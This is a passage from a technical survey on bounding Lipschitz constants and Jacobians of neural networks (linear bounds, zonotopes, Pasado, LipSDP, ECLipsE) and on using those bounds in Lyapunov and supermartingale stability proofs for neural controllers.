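For L = −1 and U = 1, this means that δJ lies between ½J − ½ and ½J + ½. No other valid pair of lines is as tight at any point strictly between L and U, because max(J, 0) is convex, so any line above it at both ends is also above the line joining those ends. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to the lower bound.

An earlier method, RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019), also bounds the Jacobian layer by layer and improves on a 2018 method called Fast-Lip. Shi and colleagues prove that RecurJac is a special case of their method that gives looser bounds. When J can have either sign, RecurJac bounds δJ by constants, L ≤ δJ ≤ U. The gap between these constants is U − L everywhere, while the gap between the sloping lines is only |L| at one end of J's range and U at the other. The constants also don't depend on J, so terms in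 J cannot cancel in later steps.

A network with two hidden layers shows the effect. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and let the output be

f = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.2) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.3)

for x in [−1, 1]. All four units are undecided. The derivative that reaches h₁ is some number t between −1 and 1, and the one that reaches h₂ is −t, so the slope of f is δ₁t − δ₂t. With constant bounds, each term lies in [−1, 1] and the slope in [−2, 2]. With sloping lines, δ₁t is at most ½t + ½ and δ₂t is at least ½t − ½. The t cancels in the difference, leaving a slope of at most 1, and by the same argument at least −1. The true slope is 1 for x between 0.2 and 0.3 and 0 almost everywhere else. The resulting Lipschitz bound of 1 is therefore exact, although the interval still includes negative slopes that never occur.

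This does not tighten the bound for the running controller. The controller has one hidden layer, so the derivatives that reach its units are the output weights, −2 and 2. Its slope is −2δ₁ − 2δ₂, and the method returns [−4, 0], as dual intervals do. Neither method uses the fact that δ₁ + δ₂ = 1 at every x other than 0. For any ReLU network with one hidden layer, sloping lines cannot improve on the interval bound for a single entry of the Jacobian once we know which units are undecided.

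### Splitting undecided units

If time remains, Shi and colleagues tighten the result by branch-and-bound, splitting on undecided units as LipBaB does. To choose each unit, the program computes a score by multiplying ½(U − L)², the area between the two sloping lines, by the weight of the unit's term in the final bound. Approximating a unit with a high score probably loosens the bound a lot.

As described in the paper, each split leaves the recorded ranges of all other units unchanged. This requires little computation, but the program can then keep activation patterns that no input produces. In the running example, it would split both units and keep the case in which both are on, so the bound would stay at 4. LipBaB avoids this by using linear programming to discard pieces that contain no inputs. The experiments suggest that the difference is usually small. On one network with 16 inputs, the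 splitting ended at 12.36 after 16 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, while the exact solver LipMIP found 12.32 after 382 seconds.

The following bounds are for the ℓ∞ norm, and the bounds for images are averages over 100 test images. TinyImageNet is a collection of colour photographs.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
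| Synthetic data, 3 layers, 64 units wide | 33.0 | 20.3 (17 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 16.3 (14 s) |
| Synthetic data, 8 layers, 32 units wide | 181 | 195 (42 s) | 35.6 (22 s) | 30.3 (60 s) |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 units wide | 3,257 | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 688 (5 s) | 397 (52 s) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 (115 s) | 5,473 (8 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |
| CIFAR10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million (30 s) | not run |
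| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 (137 s) | not run |

RecurJac's software could not handle the last two networks, so the researchers reproduced its bounds in their own. The advantage of linear bounds grows with depth. On the eight-layer network, RecurJac gave a looser bound than the product of layer norms, and linear bounds were more than five times tighter than either. On the first network in the table, LipMIP timed out after 1,000 seconds with a best upper bound of 103, three times the product of layer norms.

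Linear bounds are not always the tightest. On the shallowest network in the depth experiment, RecurJac's bound of 15.45 was closer to the exact 15.42 than the 16.00 from linear bounds without splitting. The optimality proof covers one unit at a time, so it does not guarantee a tighter final bound. Linear bounds can also become loose when the input region is large. For the 64-unit network in the first row, every local method gave 15.49 when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction. When each could vary by 0.2, linear bounds rose to 40.3, which is looser than the product of layer norms, and splitting reduced them only to 32.7. Linear bounds and the product of layer norms are both valid, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

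Bounds on the signs of derivatives are closer to what a stability proof needs. Shi and colleagues tested these on a four-layer network with 512 units per hidden layer, which predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. They let one feature range over all its values, held the others fixed, and checked whether they could prove that the prediction rises with that feature. Linear bounds proved this for age in 40 of 100 people, while RecurJac proved it in 32. The counts were 58 and 55 for years of education, and 98 and 95 for weekly working hours. These gains are much smaller than those in the table, even though the network is large.

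The method also handles other activation functions by replacing [0, 1] with the range of the function's slopes on the unit's input interval. It works best for the ℓ∞ norm because it bounds each quantity separately, and Shi and colleagues expect much looser results for ℓ₂. They also report that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult.

### Zonotopes for derivatives

A zonotope analysis writes every quantity as a sum

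c₀ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …,

in which each noise symbol eⱼ can be any number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. For instance, x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁, so x − x is exactly 0.

*A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind DeepJ, applies this to derivatives. It rewrites a program so that each derivative becomes an ordinary variable in a longer program made only of simple assignments. Any analysis for numerical programs, such as one based on zonotopes, can then bound the derivatives. The construction also covers second and higher derivatives, so it can bound how fast the Jacobian changes. With two inputs, for example, each original variable turns into four: its value, its two first derivatives and its mixed second derivative. The longer program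 reuses intermediate results wherever it can. For example, the first derivative of softplus is the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the second is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the program computes σ(z) once and both derivatives share its noise symbols.

The smooth version of the running controller, −2·s(x) + 2·s(−x) with softplus s, shows the benefit of sharing. Its slope is −2σ(x) − 2σ(−x), which equals −2 for every x. Intervals were just tight enough to prove stability on [−1, 1]. On [−2, 2], σ ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88, so intervals give a slope between −3.52 and −0.48, and the proof fails because the upper end is not below −1. A zonotope analysis can instead use linear bounds. On this region, σ(x) stays within 0.171 of 0.5 + 0.105x, and σ(−x) stays within 0.171 of 0.5 − 0.105x. Adding the two bounds cancels the x terms, so the slope lies between −2.68 and −1.32. The closed loop's slope is therefore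 at most −0.32, which proves stability on a region twice as wide.

In experiments on neural networks, Laurel and colleagues found that zonotopes gave bounds up to 4.76 times tighter than intervals for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times tighter for second derivatives. For Lipschitz constants of image classifiers, the bounds were up to 11,850 times tighter than DeepJ's. These are the best cases, and the changes applied to the images had few parameters.

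### Bounding a whole derivative rule at once

Zonotopes are exact for sums but not for products. Multiplying two of them produces terms such as e₁e₂, which the analysis must replace with a new noise symbol unrelated to the old ones. Derivative calculations contain many products because the chain rule adds one for every function and the product rule turns one multiplication into two. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian et al., 2023) presents Pasado, a tool that therefore treats each of the chain, product and quotient rules as a single operation.

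Take the chain rule for the sigmoid. If a unit has input x, and the derivative passed along to it is y, the result is

g(x, y) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·y.

Let x and y range over [−1, 1]. Pasado evaluates g on a grid of points and fits a plane Ax + By + C to the results by linear regression, which here gives about 0.231y. The plane is not a sound bound by itself, so Pasado also finds the largest distance D between g and the plane over the whole square. It can compute D exactly by checking a handful of points. Every stationary point of the difference inside the square is a saddle point, so the extremes must lie on the edges. On the edges where x is fixed, g is linear in y, so only the corners matter. On the edges where y is fixed, the other candidates for the extremes are solutions of an equation in x alone. Here the largest distance is about 0.035 and occurs at the corners.

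Pasado then returns 0.231y + 0.035e with one new symbol e. Applying standard zonotope rules to the sigmoid and the two multiplications in turn gives 0.25y with an error of 0.053 and three new symbols. Pasado also finds the exact range of g, [−0.25, 0.25], by the same check of edges and corners. The zonotope calculation gives about ±0.30, and intervals applied to one operation at a time give ±0.53.

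For the product rule, checking 16 corners is enough. The quotient rule also requires solving some cubic equations. The chain rule version covers the sigmoid, tanh, the exponential, the logarithm, the normal distribution function and several powers and roots. All of these functions are smooth, and they do not include ReLU.

One of Pasado's tests resembles a closed loop. A neural network predicted the rate of change of a chemical's concentration, and a simulation fed each new concentration back into the network for up to 16 time steps. Laurel and colleagues bounded how the final concentration responds to a reaction rate, under 512 combinations of input ranges and simulation settings. Interval analysis gave useless bounds, wider than 10²⁰, in 492 of them. Pasado's bounds were on average 1.65 times narrower than those from ordinary zonotopes. In one setting, Pasado proved for all 16 steps that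 a higher reaction rate lowers the concentration, while the zonotope analysis could no longer prove this after step 12. Pasado was also faster, taking 47 seconds rather than 81, because it carried fewer noise symbols.

The paper's headline improvement is much larger than a factor of 1.65. On its largest MNIST classifier, a convolutional network with more than 25,000 intermediate neurons, Pasado's local Lipschitz bounds were up to 2,750 times tighter than those of the earlier zonotope analysis. Pasado took 191 seconds on average, compared with 212 for zonotopes and 115 for intervals. But the input change had only one parameter, the amount of haze, and the bounds were still enormous. The largest reduction the paper reports in the bound is 1.99 × 10¹¹. If this occurred in the same setting as the 2,750-fold improvement, Pasado's own bound was about 70 million. On smaller networks with less than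 0.001 of haze, Pasado and the zonotope analysis gave nearly equal bounds.

A more useful comparison comes from predicting income from census data, where Laurel and colleagues let five features vary at once for a network with two hidden layers of ten tanh units. For small ranges, zonotopes and Pasado proved about the same number of monotonic relationships. For medium ranges, between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations either way, the zonotope count fell almost to zero while Pasado's stayed high. For larger ranges, every method failed for most features. Pasado's implementation assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding errors.

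### Slope restrictions and semidefinite programs

For the ℓ₂ norm, entry-by-entry bounds are often loose. A different approach bounds the ℓ₂ Lipschitz constant directly, from what is known about the slope of each unit. Consider two inputs to the network, and let Δv be the resulting difference in some unit's input and Δφ the difference in its output. If the activation function has slopes between α and β, then Δφ lies between αΔv and βΔv, which is the same as

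(Δφ − αΔv)(Δφ − βΔv) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each unit j a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² + Σ λⱼ(Δφⱼ − αⱼΔvⱼ)(Δφⱼ − βⱼΔvⱼ) ≥ 0

for all possible differences, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. The sum is never positive for a real pair of inputs, so the inequality forces ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. The left side is quadratic in the differences. The condition therefore says that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation, can find the smallest L for which suitable multipliers exist.

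The choice of multipliers can greatly affect how tight the bound is. The first example of a loose product bound was a network with W₁ = [10, 0; 0, 0.1] and W₂ = [0.1, 10], whose true ℓ₂ constant is √2. The semidefinite program gives exactly √2 for this network when each unit has its own multiplier.

| Choice of multipliers | Bound on L |
|---|---|
| None (product of layer norms) | 100 |
| One for the layer, from a formula | 70.7 |
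| One for the layer, optimised | 50.5 |
| One for each unit, optimised | 1.41 |

The two units have weights of very different sizes, and separate multipliers can rescale each unit accordingly. But the multipliers do not help with the running controller, for which the program returns 4, because the slope restrictions also treat that controller's two units as independent.

LipSDP becomes slow as networks get deeper, because its matrix contains every layer. It took 1,827 seconds on the eight-layer network in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits the matrix into small pieces. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours in the matrix, so the method can eliminate one layer at a time, as in solving a system of equations by substitution. For fixed multipliers, the resulting chain of small conditions is equivalent to the original large condition. A "messenger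 matrix" Mᵢ contains all the information about the first i layers that the conditions for later layers require.

The saving comes from choosing the multipliers in the same order. At layer i, the program looks for multipliers that allow the largest number c for which

Mᵢ − c·Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁

has no negative eigenvalue. It then fixes them and moves on, so the run time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The final bound can be looser than LipSDP's, because the program commits to each choice before it reaches the later layers. Users can select one multiplier per unit, one per layer, or a formula that needs no optimisation at all. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the formula as optimal for a single multiplier per layer when the lower slope bounds are zero, but in the example above, optimising the multiplier improves the bound from 70.7 to 50.5.

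The method uses local information to narrow the slope ranges layer by layer. Suppose the input region is a ball with centre c and radius r. The messenger matrix gives a Lipschitz constant Lⱼ from the network's input to the input of each unit j in the next layer, so the unit's input stays within r·Lⱼ of its value at c. For the running controller with c = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the first unit's input lies in [0.1, 0.9] and the second's in [−0.9, −0.1], so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0, and the bound is exactly 2. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the slope ranges never worsens the optimal bound of the full matrix condition.

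The choice of global slope range also affects how tight the bound is. Xu and Sivaranjani give [0, 1] as the standard range for the sigmoid. This range is valid but loose. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 from earlier literature. Using [0, 1] instead of [0, 1/4] multiplies the semidefinite bound by four for each sigmoid layer, or by 64 for three layers. ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses 1/4 as the upper limit when it refines the ranges.

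Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, with a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 as the region. They report that their method ran several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite programs and gave significantly tighter bounds than global methods. Results on random weights are a limited guide to trained controllers, whose weights have more structure.

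### Choosing a method for a controller

In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still treat derivative bound propagation and convex relaxations as separate families of methods. For a controller, the choice between them depends mostly on what information the safety proof requires.

| | Linear bounds on the backward graph | Pasado | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ∞ | Any, computed from the entries | ℓ₂ |
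| Signed bounds on entries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation functions | ReLU and others with known slope ranges | Smooth functions | ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, ELU and similar |
| Large test case | Six-layer convolutional network on TinyImageNet | Convolutional network with over 25,000 neurons, one input parameter | 25 layers of 60 units |

Converting a Lipschitz bound from one norm to another can make it much looser. For a network with d inputs, an ℓ₂ constant may have to be multiplied by as much as √d to be a valid ℓ∞ constant. The networks in Shi and colleagues' first experiments had 16 inputs, so the conversion multiplied LipSDP's results by 4 and, as they acknowledge, made the comparison unfavourable to it. If a controller outputs a single command, its ℓ∞ constant is also a valid ℓ₂ bound without correction, because it is never smaller than the ℓ₂ constant.

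ECLipsE-Gen-Local can bound the size of one chosen input's effect on one chosen output, but not its sign. An engineer can still get the sign by bounding the difference between the controller and a known linear one, such as −2x. If that difference, u + 2x, has a Lipschitz constant below 1 on some interval, then the slope of u lies between −3 and −1 there, and the closed loop ẋ = x + u is stable if its equilibrium lies in that interval. For the running controller, u + 2x is zero everywhere, but the slope restrictions give a Lipschitz bound of 2 near the kink, so this test fails too.

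Linear bounds took 6 seconds per region for the 64-unit network, so a proof over a thousand regions would take about 100 minutes if the program handled them one at a time. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can carry out for many regions at once. The formula version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local also avoids optimisation entirely, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend it for calculations that have to run while the system is operating.

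## Proving a safety condition from sampled states and a Lipschitz constant

The simplest proof that uses a Lipschitz constant checks a condition at many states and extends each check to the states around it. Let g be a function of the state that must not be positive anywhere in a region, such as the rate of change of an energy. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ∞ norm, and that a computer finds g(c) ≤ −m at some state c. For any other state x,

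g(x) ≤ g(c) + L‖x − c‖ ≤ −m + L‖x − c‖.

The right side is at most zero when every coordinate of x is within m/L of the corresponding coordinate of c. The check at c therefore proves the condition on the whole box of half-width m/L around c. If such boxes cover the region and every centre passes with margin m, the condition holds at every state in the region.

### The cost of the grid

For the region [−1, 1]ⁿ with L = 20 and m = 0.1, each box has half-width 0.005, so covering it takes 200 boxes per axis and 200ⁿ in total.

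| States | Boxes with L = 20 | Boxes with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 10¹² |

A computer that checks a million boxes per second takes 0.04 seconds to check the grid for two states and about two years for six. Halving L divides the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, or 64 for six states. The product of layer norms was about 70 times too large for the small network in the first section, and an error of that size in L would multiply the number of boxes in a six-state grid by more than 10¹¹.

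The half-width depends on g only through the ratio m/L, so multiplying g by a positive constant doesn't change it. If L is defined with the ℓ₂ norm, the half-width must shrink to m/(L√n), because the corners of a box with half-width h are h√n from its centre.

### Lyapunov decrease as the condition

For a stability proof, g comes from a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium x = 0 and positive elsewhere in the region. In continuous time, V falls along trajectories if, for every x other than 0,

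V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use these conditions to prove that trajectories converge to the equilibrium from any set {x : V(x) ≤ r} that lies inside the checked region. A trajectory that starts in such a set stays there, because V would have to rise for it to leave. The proof does not cover the whole checked region, because a trajectory could leave that region while V is still falling.

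In discrete time, the condition is g(x) = V(x⁺) − V(x) < 0, where x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) is the next state. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, build a constant for g out of the constants L_π of the controller, L_f of the plant and L_V of the certificate V, all in the ℓ₁ norm. Suppose that two states are a distance d apart. Their commands differ by at most L_π·d, so the pairs of state and command differ by at most (1 + L_π)d. The next states then differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)d, and the values of V at those next states by L_V times as much. Subtracting V(x) adds another L_V·d. In total, g has the constant

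K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

This formula is quick to evaluate but can be very loose. In the running example with steps of 0.1 time units, x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u) = 0.9x. Let V(x) = |x|. Then g(x) = −0.1|x|, whose true constant is 0.1. Since x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, the constants in the formula are L_V = 1, L_π = 2 and L_f = 1.1. They give K = 1.1 × 3 + 1 = 4.3, which is 43 times too large. Part of the excess arises because the formula applies L_f = 1.1 to changes in both the state and the command, although the command's coefficient is only 0.1. Using separate constants for the two gives 1.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.3 for the next state instead of 3.3. This reduces K to 2.3, and the remaining excess comes from ignoring signs.

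A Lyapunov condition also has no margin at the equilibrium, because g(0) = 0. In the example, the margin at x is 0.1|x|. Proving the decrease for x between 0.01 and 1 with K = 4.3 takes about 2,100 cells on a uniform grid, because every cell must be narrow enough for the smallest margin. If each cell is as wide as its own margin allows, 99 are enough. Both grids need more cells to get closer to 0, and no finite number of cells reaches it.

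Researchers therefore treat a small region around the equilibrium separately. Lechner and colleagues assume that the state cannot leave this region once it has entered, and prove that the state reaches it. Hu and colleagues use a local argument inside a small ball, based on linearising the closed loop. This argument requires a controller without a kink at the equilibrium. Outside the ball, they use an SMT solver instead of a Lipschitz grid. The solver searches for a state that violates the condition and returns a proof if it can rule out every candidate.

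### What a norm discards

The calculation with K = 4.3 proved stability outside a small interval, although K contains no information about signs, because the samples supplied it. At each centre the program evaluates the controller, which shows that the command pushes the state towards zero. K only limits how quickly the command can change nearby.

At the equilibrium the command is zero and this information disappears. What remains is the slope. If all we know about the running controller's slope is the Lipschitz constant 2, the slope of the closed loop lies in

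1 + [−2, 2] = [−1, 3].

The upper end comes from u = +2x, the unstable controller from the first section, which has the same Lipschitz constant. The constant alone therefore doesn't prove stability. Using the signed slope −2 does, because 1 − 2 = −1 is negative.

A norm is sufficient if the plant is stable without control, because it limits how much the controller can destabilize the plant. For ẋ = −3x + u, the same controller bound gives a closed-loop slope in [−5, −1], so every controller with Lipschitz constant 2 and u = 0 at x = 0 is safe.

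### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

One way to get a smaller grid is to train networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value γ. Constraining each layer's weights so that they stretch no vector keeps that layer's constant at most 1. Multiplying the network's input and output by √γ then gives the whole network a constant of at most γ, for any weights reached in training.

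Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compare three ways to build such layers. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Orthogonal layers use matrices that preserve length, which the Cayley transform can produce from freely chosen numbers. As Luo and colleagues define it, the transform turns a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into

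(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

For B = [0, −2; 2, 0] the result is [0, −1; 1, 0], a rotation by 90 degrees. Changing the 2 changes the angle of rotation but not the vector's length, so an ordinary training algorithm can adjust B without constraints. Wang and Manchester introduced sandwich layers in 2023. These use two matrices per layer and constrain them jointly, which leaves the network more freedom. In Wei and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the certified region covered on average 60% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61% with orthogonal layers and 74% with sandwich layers.

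The built-in constant is a product of layer bounds, so it can exclude useful controllers. Limiting the product to 2 rules out the controller from the running example, whose true constant is 2 but whose layer norms multiply to 4. Halving its output weights meets the limit but gives u = −x. The closed loop is then ẋ = 0, so the state stays where it starts instead of returning to the equilibrium.

The limit on a controller's Lipschitz constant also cannot be arbitrarily small. A controller with u = 0 at x = 0 cannot stabilise ẋ = x + u unless its constant exceeds 1, because u would otherwise never be large enough to reverse the growth caused by the x term. Wei and colleagues set each controller's limit equal to or slightly above the norm of a standard linear controller for the same plant. The limits are 38 for the pendulum and 84 for a cart balancing a pole.

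V is different because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. Scaling V down can therefore always bring its Lipschitz constant within a limit, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor. In the experiments, halving the limit for V cut the main verification time for an eight-state robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues explain that such a speedup can be misleading because their program works to a fixed absolute precision, which is coarser relative to the measured quantity when V is flatter.

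### Higher-order bounds

In continuous time, the constant for V̇ also involves the second derivatives of V. By the product rule, and leaving out disturbances, Wei and colleagues bound it by

H_V·C_f + γ_V·(C_x + γ_π·C_u).

Here γ_V and γ_π are the built-in constants of V and the controller, H_V bounds the second derivatives of V, C_f bounds the speed of the plant, and C_x and C_u bound how strongly the plant reacts to the state and the command. For their pendulum, C_x = 9.81 and C_u = 1, so the second term is 9.81 + 38 = 47.8. The speed is at most 25 and their general formula gives an H_V of about 2.2, so the first term is 54. The total is about 102 for a system with only two state variables.

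A Taylor expansion reduces the dependence on such constants. Let c be the centre of a box, v the vector of its half-widths and Φ = −g the function that must not be negative. The Lipschitz bound is

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(c) − L‖v‖.

If H bounds the second derivatives of Φ, then also

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(c) − |∇Φ(c)|·v − ½H‖v‖².

The program computes the gradient at c exactly for each box, so only the last term relies on a worst-case constant, and that term shrinks with the square of the box's size. This helps most where the condition comes closest to failing, because the gradient is zero at an interior minimum of Φ. With one state, a margin of 0.1 and H = 20, a box centred on such a minimum can have a half-width of 0.1, compared with only 0.005 using a Lipschitz constant of 20.

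Wei and colleagues combine these bounds, and similar ones with third derivatives, in a branch-and-bound search that splits every box that the bounds leave unresolved. They also derive formulas for the worst-case number of boxes. For four states, a unit cube, L = H = 1 and a precision of 10⁻⁶, the formulas give about 10²⁵ boxes with the Lipschitz bound and 10¹³ with the second-derivative bound.

They trained V and the controller together for six systems with disturbances. Outside a ball of radius μ, V must decrease at a given rate for every disturbance up to a known size. The program also checks that V is positive away from the origin and that the ball fits inside a set {V ≤ r} within the region. If all three conditions hold, every trajectory that starts close enough to the origin ends up within a fixed distance of it. The table shows times for checking the decrease condition, the slowest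 of the three, when V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units. The times for dReal, an SMT solver, are on a CPU, and the other two columns are for a GPU.

| System | States | Higher-order bounds | Lipschitz bound alone | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | About 989 s, or over 1 h |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | Not reported | 3.8 s |
| Third-order benchmark | 3 | 1.3 s | Not reported | About 107 s, or over 1 h |
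| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | Over 4 h | Over 4 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 506 s | Not reported | Over 6 h |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | 9.5 h | Over 12 h | Over 12 h |

With two states, the Lipschitz bound alone was fastest. With four, it failed, and the higher-order bounds took 13 seconds. Their computation time grew to 9.5 hours as the number of states increased further, which shows that they delay exponential growth but don't prevent it. Wei and colleagues call scaling to very high dimensions a fundamental challenge.

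The controller probably accounts for part of this computation. The controllers for the quadrotor and the arm are ReLU networks, which have no second derivatives at their kinks, so the controller still enters the expansion through its Lipschitz constant γ_π, in a term proportional to the size of the box rather than its square. The check that V is positive, which involves neither the controller nor the plant, took only 9 seconds for the arm. Signed bounds on the controller's Jacobian could replace γ_π in the expansion, but they would have to be computed for each box.

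The certified regions covered 72% of the state space for the pendulum and 5% for the cart and pole, compared with 23% and 0.2% for the linear controllers. Small percentages are partly due to the geometry of higher-dimensional spaces. On a ring of coupled systems, the certified share fell from 87% with two states to 0.85% with eight, but even the largest ball that fits in an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

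The search reports success if its lower bound reaches zero, or if its upper bound is not negative and the two bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In the second case, the condition could fail by up to 10⁻⁶. This is harmless for the pendulum, where the required decrease is at least 0.006. For the last three systems in the table, the required decrease just outside the excluded ball is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so a run that ends in the second way does not strictly prove that V decreases there.

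### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

If the disturbance is random, V may rise on an unlucky step even though the system is safe. Lechner and colleagues therefore require only that V falls on average. Their certificate, a ranking supermartingale, is a nonnegative function V whose expected value after one step satisfies

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside a target region, for some fixed ε > 0. They prove that the state then reaches the region with probability 1, and that this takes at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average from the state x₀. With V(x₀) = 10 and ε = 0.1, for example, the average is at most 100 steps, and the chance of needing 1,000 or more is at most 10%.

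V and the controller are both neural networks. A learning program proposes V, and a verifier checks at each grid point that the expected value of V falls by more than τK, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. To bound the expected value, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, uses interval arithmetic to bound V(x⁺) from above on each, and adds up the results weighted by bounds on the cells' probabilities. Sampling disturbances at random would give only a statistical bound. If the check fails, the program retrains V and the verifier checks it again. Training also penalises a large L_V, because it increases K and so requires a finer grid.

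Lechner and colleagues verified two systems with two state variables each, a linear system with limited commands and a pendulum. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The finer grid, with τ = 0.002, requires at least 52,500 points to cover the region they checked. That is a small number, but the region was also small, with the absolute values of the two state variables adding up to at most 0.5.

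Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, study the harder requirement that the system reach a goal without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least ρ. The certificate V is at most 1 at every starting state, at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, and falls on average in between. For ρ = 99%, V must be at least 100 at every unsafe state. A nonnegative quantity that starts at or below 1 and never rises on average reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, which gives the guarantee.

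Such a V must be extremely steep when the probability ρ is high. For ρ = 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe states. If these are 0.5 apart, L_V is at least about two million. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8, so the network's Lipschitz constant can be as low as 28.

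Taking the logarithm makes the error proportional to V. Without it, a global Lipschitz constant allows the same absolute error everywhere, so the steepness of V near the unsafe set also enlarges the error near the starting states, where V is small. With logarithms, an error of τK in the exponent multiplies V by e^(τK). In an example with ρ = 99.99%, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and V = e⁵ ≈ 148, the logarithmic condition requires the expected next value to be below 145.5. The direct condition requires it to be below 148 − 200 = −52, which is impossible because V is positive. To match the logarithmic condition, the direct condition would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis.

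Badings and colleagues also tighten the constants by giving each unit its own weight in the norm and by splitting ReLU(x) into ½x + ½|x|. On a small example, these steps lower the product bound from 10 to 4, the exact constant. Where a check fails, their verifier refines the grid only if refinement could help. If the true condition already fails at the grid point, no finer grid can make the certificate valid, so the verifier returns the point to the learning program as a counterexample. With these changes, they verified requirements with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

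### Proved and estimated constants

All of these arguments require L to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Estimates from samples are usually too small, because the largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample cannot exceed the true constant, apart from rounding errors.

A modest underestimate of the Lipschitz constant leaves large gaps in a grid. Jordan and Dimakis's estimate from 1,000 random points was 42% too low. If an engineer sized the grid's boxes from an estimate that low, each check would prove the condition only on the inner 58% of its box along each axis. The proven region would be 34% of the box's area with two states and 4% of its volume with six.

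*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) uses estimated Lipschitz constants in a safety filter for a flexible aircraft wing with five states. Before deployment, the method simulates many states and stores commands that kept the wing within its limits. In flight, the controller averages the stored commands of nearby states. The filter then uses the plant's Lipschitz constants to predict how far the next state can deviate from a stored, safe next state. It accepts the command if this deviation is smaller than the safety margin; otherwise, a fallback takes over.

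The paper describes this as a guarantee that the limits hold, but the argument requires a bound on the plant's slope all the way from the current state to the stored state. At every time step, the filter estimates the constants from one very small perturbation of each state component, which measures the slope only at the current state. Kostelac and colleagues leave global estimation to future work. For a smooth plant, a proved bound H on the second derivatives would provide the missing bound, since the slope can change by at most H times the distance from the current state.

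The filter's formula has another flaw that exact constants would not fix. It bounds the deviation of each state component using only that component's distance from the stored value and the difference in commands. Suppose the wing's current state matches a stored state except for its vertical velocity, and the commands are equal. The formula then gives a bound of zero on the difference between the next vertical positions, although they differ by the velocity difference times the time step. A sound version would add the effects of all components, using a bound on every entry of the plant's Jacobian. The error is small over a one-millisecond step, but a proof has to include it.

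Kostelac and colleagues also ran 1,000 ten-second simulations with random gusts. The average peak vertical displacement was 6.9 mm with their controller and 8.0 mm with conventional predictive control. If 1,000 independent runs contain no violation, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided real gusts resemble the simulated ones. Such a result would not rule out a state within the limits that leads to a violation.

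Estimated Lipschitz constants have other sound uses. A single sampled ratio above a claimed constant disproves the claim, and Luo and colleagues search numerically for the steepest slopes of activation functions to check constants they have proved. An estimate can also guide the choice of grid size before the lengthy computation of a proved bound.

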